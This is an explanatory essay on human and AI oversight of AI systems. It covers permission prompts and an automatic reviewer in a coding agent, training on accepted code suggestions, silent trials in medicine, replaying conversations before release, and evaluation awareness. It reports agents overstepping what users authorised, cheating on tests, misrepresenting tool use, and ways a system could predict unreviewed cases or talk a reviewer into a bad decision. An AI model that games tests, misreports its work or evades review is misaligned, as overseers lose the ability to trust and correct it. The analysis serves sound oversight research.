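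At least one model seems to correct runs better when it knows they have failed. When GPT-6.1 Sol examined failed runs afterwards, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models that did both jobs showed no significant difference. As a live supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and in 81% of its interventions on failing runs it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then read the right policy and still make the same mistake later, when the supervisor had no interventions left.

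The supervisors could not look anything up themselves, so requesting information used up their only intervention. A purchasing manager who could check the company register before deciding would not have to use her intervention this way. She might do better for that reason alone, though the experiment included no human supervisors.

The agents in this office made unintentional mistakes, and none of them trained against the supervisor. A single small model produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. The Road Runner agent took 16 million frames to find the Blocker's weak spot, and a system that learned from every intervention might also find a supervisor's weak spots.

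The results also depend on the supervisor seeing every irreversible action. If a person reviewed a random 1% of them, a run with 17 such actions would have about a 16% chance of having even one reviewed. An AI supervisor could screen every irreversible action and flag the suspicious ones for the manager. She would also review a separate random sample to find what the AI had missed.

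## Evidence from deployed systems

Software companies and hospitals already use parts of Christiano's scheme on real work, though none of the practices below combines them all.

| Practice | Does the proposal wait? | Does a person decide without seeing it? | How are cases chosen? | Does the result train the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents that ask permission | Yes | No | Every action that needs permission | Not in the published accounts |
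| Code completion trained on users' choices | Yes, until the user accepts | No | Every suggestion shown | Yes, within hours |
| Silent trials in medicine | Yes, and nobody acts on it | Yes | All suitable patients for a limited time | Between trials, if at all |
| Replaying real conversations with a new model | Yes, and it never reaches the user | No, an AI model grades it | At random | No, it informs the decision to release |

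### Permission prompts

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

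About 62% of users had also at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which covers millions of interactions, found that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which Christiano calls having a human on the loop.

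An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether people are reviewing carefully. Suppose a share b of proposals is bad, the user catches a share c of the bad ones, and she also refuses a share e of the good ones. Then

approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)e.

If 3% of proposals are bad and a reviewer refuses exactly those, she approves 97%. She also approves 97% if 10% are bad and she refuses only three in ten of those, or if she reads nothing and refuses 3% of proposals at random. The approval rate shows only that the bad proposals she stopped were at most 3% of the total.

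Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast with single commands as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but plans also give people more to disagree with. Someone can reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, but she would seldom have that reason to reject a command that lists files.

Measuring c requires planting proposals known to be bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the reviewer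 had allowed.

Tiredness explains part of the result. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even at the start they missed about five out of six, so asking less often would not have been enough. People protecting their own files might take more care than paid testers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts.

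If real users caught only 13.6% of bad commands, as in the experiment, and never refused a good one, 22% of all commands would have to be bad to produce the 3% refusal rate. That seems far too high for routine programming, so most refusals are probably ordinary disagreements, such as when a user wants to run the command later or do the job differently.

In Christiano's approval version, the purchasing manager could fall into the same habit. A company could check for this by occasionally adding proposals it knows are bad, such as a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist, and counting how many she catches. It would have to leave these out of its estimate of the system's error rate. The imitation version avoids the problem because she isn't shown a proposal to approve.

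### An automatic reviewer that ignores explanations

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Existing permission rules let some actions through, and a second AI model checks the riskier ones before they take effect. This second model is similar to the AI supervisor in the simulated back office, but it works on users' real projects.

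In the version that Anthropic described in March, the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments or the results of earlier commands. Otherwise the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed, and hidden instructions in a web page could reach the reviewer through the results. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. This is evidence against attaching justifications to proposals, at least when the justifications come from the system under review and the reviewer can't check them.

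The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, if an employee in a purchasing office wrote "sort out the printer contract" and a system tried to cancel it, the reviewer might identify that cancelling is hard to undo but still treat the message as permission.

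When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The reviewer also checks the next attempt, whereas Christiano's approval procedure would usually let a repeated proposal through. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic later compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm, and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used which mode and for what. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

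### Training on accepted suggestions

Code completion tools suggest the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Each suggestion is an unexecuted proposal, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key or ignores by continuing to type. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company Cursor uses these decisions as training data for its model, Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day.

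The model has to decide whether to suggest anything at all, because a wrong suggestion is distracting. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues use as an illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer will accept with probability p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Christiano's challenger makes the same kind of choice when it decides whether to object, but its threshold is 50%.

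The training method requires feedback on the current model's suggestions, because feedback on an older model's would bias the update. Cursor therefore releases new versions to users throughout the day. Rolling one out and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. This is the delay k in Christiano's definition of low stakes, and it is very short by industry standards. Even so, Tab handles some 25 to 33 million requests in that time. Cursor can tolerate this because a bad suggestion usually wastes a second or two of the programmer's time.

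The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30, the new one would have shown 79, and users would have accepted about 30 and ignored 49 instead of 70. According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, the company has since applied the method to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, where a mistake can waste much more than a second of the user's time.

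The gain in acceptance doesn't show that the code got better. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally trained its completion tool, Copilot, to maximise its acceptance rate, then found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time would score 0.70 on average. A twenty-line function that they accept 20% of the time would average −0.05, although it might save ten minutes whenever it was right. Cursor's real reward takes the size of a suggestion into account. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and a later model raised that number by 20%.

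Counting the code that programmers keep is better than counting the suggestions they accept, because some programmers accept a suggestion just to read it properly, then delete it. But code can also stay because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it. The programmer decides in a moment, with the suggestion in front of her, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. To give the kind of considered judgement Christiano wanted from the overseer, she would have to work out the problem before deciding.

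Completion tools could collect such judgements with little effort by preparing a suggestion and keeping it hidden in a small random share of cases. Whatever the programmer typed next would be a reference action that the suggestion had not influenced, and a discriminator could compare the two. At Tab's volume, even Christiano's illustrative rate of 0.001% would provide about 4,000 comparisons a day. The programmer would lose very little and wouldn't need to know about the comparison. Jackson and colleagues don't describe this kind of comparison. In their example, the reward is zero whenever the model shows nothing, whatever the programmer types.

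### Silent trials

Hospitals run silent trials, in which a model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, while clinicians treat them without seeing the predictions. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) places this stage between work on stored data and a study in which predictions can affect care.

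In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested their model for predicting which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. They measured its accuracy by the probability that it would rank an infant with an obstruction above one without. This fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers traced the failure to distribution shift. The new patients differed in age and in the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The silent trial showed that a model that had seemed ready for use was useless, and no infant's treatment depended on it during the trial.

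A silent trial resembles the imitation version more closely than permission prompts do, because the human decision is independent of the proposal. The main difference is that a silent trial ends. Clinicians then see the predictions, so their decisions are no longer independent, and a later change in image format could go unnoticed. The hospital could prevent this by hiding the predictions for a small random share of patients for as long as it uses the model. That would be counterfactual oversight without the training step, but it would raise an ethical problem if the model had become better than the clinicians.

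Comparing a model with human decisions also measures agreement, which isn't always what matters. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor independently treats her in time, she recovers and the prediction looks wrong. If the model is scored against the doctor's decision instead, it gets no credit for detecting something the doctor missed. The purchasing office would have both problems. If the manager refused a supplier, nobody could see whether it would have failed, and if the system found forty unused laptops she had overlooked, it would only appear to disagree with her.

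OpenAI does something similar to a silent trial before it releases a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew random user messages from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply, which the user never saw. An AI grader checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the results to predict how often each kind would occur after release.

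For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, across several releases. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7. In the forecast for GPT-5.4, however, the replay method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

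Williams and colleagues attributed most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real product. Replay was even harder for coding agents, whose next step depends on files and web pages that have since changed, so OpenAI had another language model simulate the agent's tools. At first, only 11.6% of the simulated runs passed as real when a discriminator compared them with real ones. Giving the simulator a copy of the original files and a database of past tool responses raised the share to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A company that samples proposals from its live system doesn't have to recreate the agent's setting, because each action is proposed in the real one.

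Random sampling misses rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial tests for anything rarer.

### Models that suspect a test

Adversarial tests are less informative when the model suspects it is being tested, and this problem gets worse as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

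A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed what the model did.

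Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In a tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a few days.

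*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did change performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models apparently behaved according to what they thought the tester wanted, and they often guessed wrong. Engineers therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount on the assumption that models behave better in tests.

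Invented details can reveal that a test is staged. The company's name may be unfamiliar, the files may all date from the same afternoon, or the temptation may be too convenient. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of the replayed conversations.

Christiano's method leaves no such clues because it picks the cases for review late, from real decisions. The system may still suspect a review, but no more often in reviewed cases than in others, so its suspicion doesn't distort the comparison.

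Suppose a purchasing system cheats on 34% of requests that it takes for real and on 7% of those it takes for tests, and it suspects a test in 5.4% of real requests. Its true rate of cheating is then

0.054 × 7% + 0.946 × 34% = 32.5%.

A staged test that the system always recognised would give 7%. A random sample of real decisions would give 32.5% on average, because it would include requests the system mistook for tests as often as they occur in real use. The numbers come from different models, so they only illustrate how large the error could be.

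Practical arrangements can make it predictable which orders will be reviewed. If the office reviews only orders that arrive during the manager's nine-to-five day, a system with access to the time can predict that its night orders will not be reviewed. If urgent orders are exempt, it can predict the same for any order marked urgent. The office therefore has to include night and urgent orders in the draw. When one is drawn, the office can either hold it until the manager is available or carry it out and have the manager decide afterwards without seeing what the system did. The second option gives up the protection for that order but keeps the sample representative.

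Unpredictable sampling also doesn't deter a system with aims of its own. If the system gains g from a bad order that goes through and loses L when a review stops the order, then at a sampling rate p the order is worth proposing whenever (1 − p)g > pL. At a 1% rate, L must exceed 99g to make the order unattractive. The training score doesn't include gains from unreviewed orders, so a system that cares only about that score has no reason to take the risk. Random sampling can't determine whether a capable model cares only about its score, which is the inner alignment question again, but it can produce evidence if the system often proposes bad orders.

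### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Human oversight is also becoming a legal duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, which include those used to judge a person's creditworthiness, such as for a personal loan, or to choose between job applicants. A system that buys laptops would normally not be covered.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act, which was adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists as high-risk and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The date for a particular system depends on that amendment.

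Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation" and stop the system safely.

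Sampled review would help a bank with the first group of duties. A loan officer who decides twenty random applications a day before seeing the system's answers gets a fair picture of where it goes wrong, and its answers can't bias her. In this respect, the imitation version fits the Act better than a permission prompt for every loan would. Such prompts would let a bank show that a person had approved each decision, but the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that this approval might be worth little.

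The power to reverse any decision is harder to provide by sampling. At a 1% rate, 99 out of 100 refusals take effect without the loan officer knowing about them. The article requires that she be able to override a decision, not that she examine every one, so sampling doesn't seem to breach its wording. But oversight is weak if she can override only the decisions she happens to see. The bank could give applicants a simple way to ask for a human decision and let her open any file and change the result. It would also need a stop control, and a rule for how many bad decisions in a sample should lead her to use it.

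That works for loans because a bank can reverse a refusal a week later, but a person or an automatic reviewer would have to check decisions that are harder to undo before they take effect. The Act doesn't allow sampling when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses.
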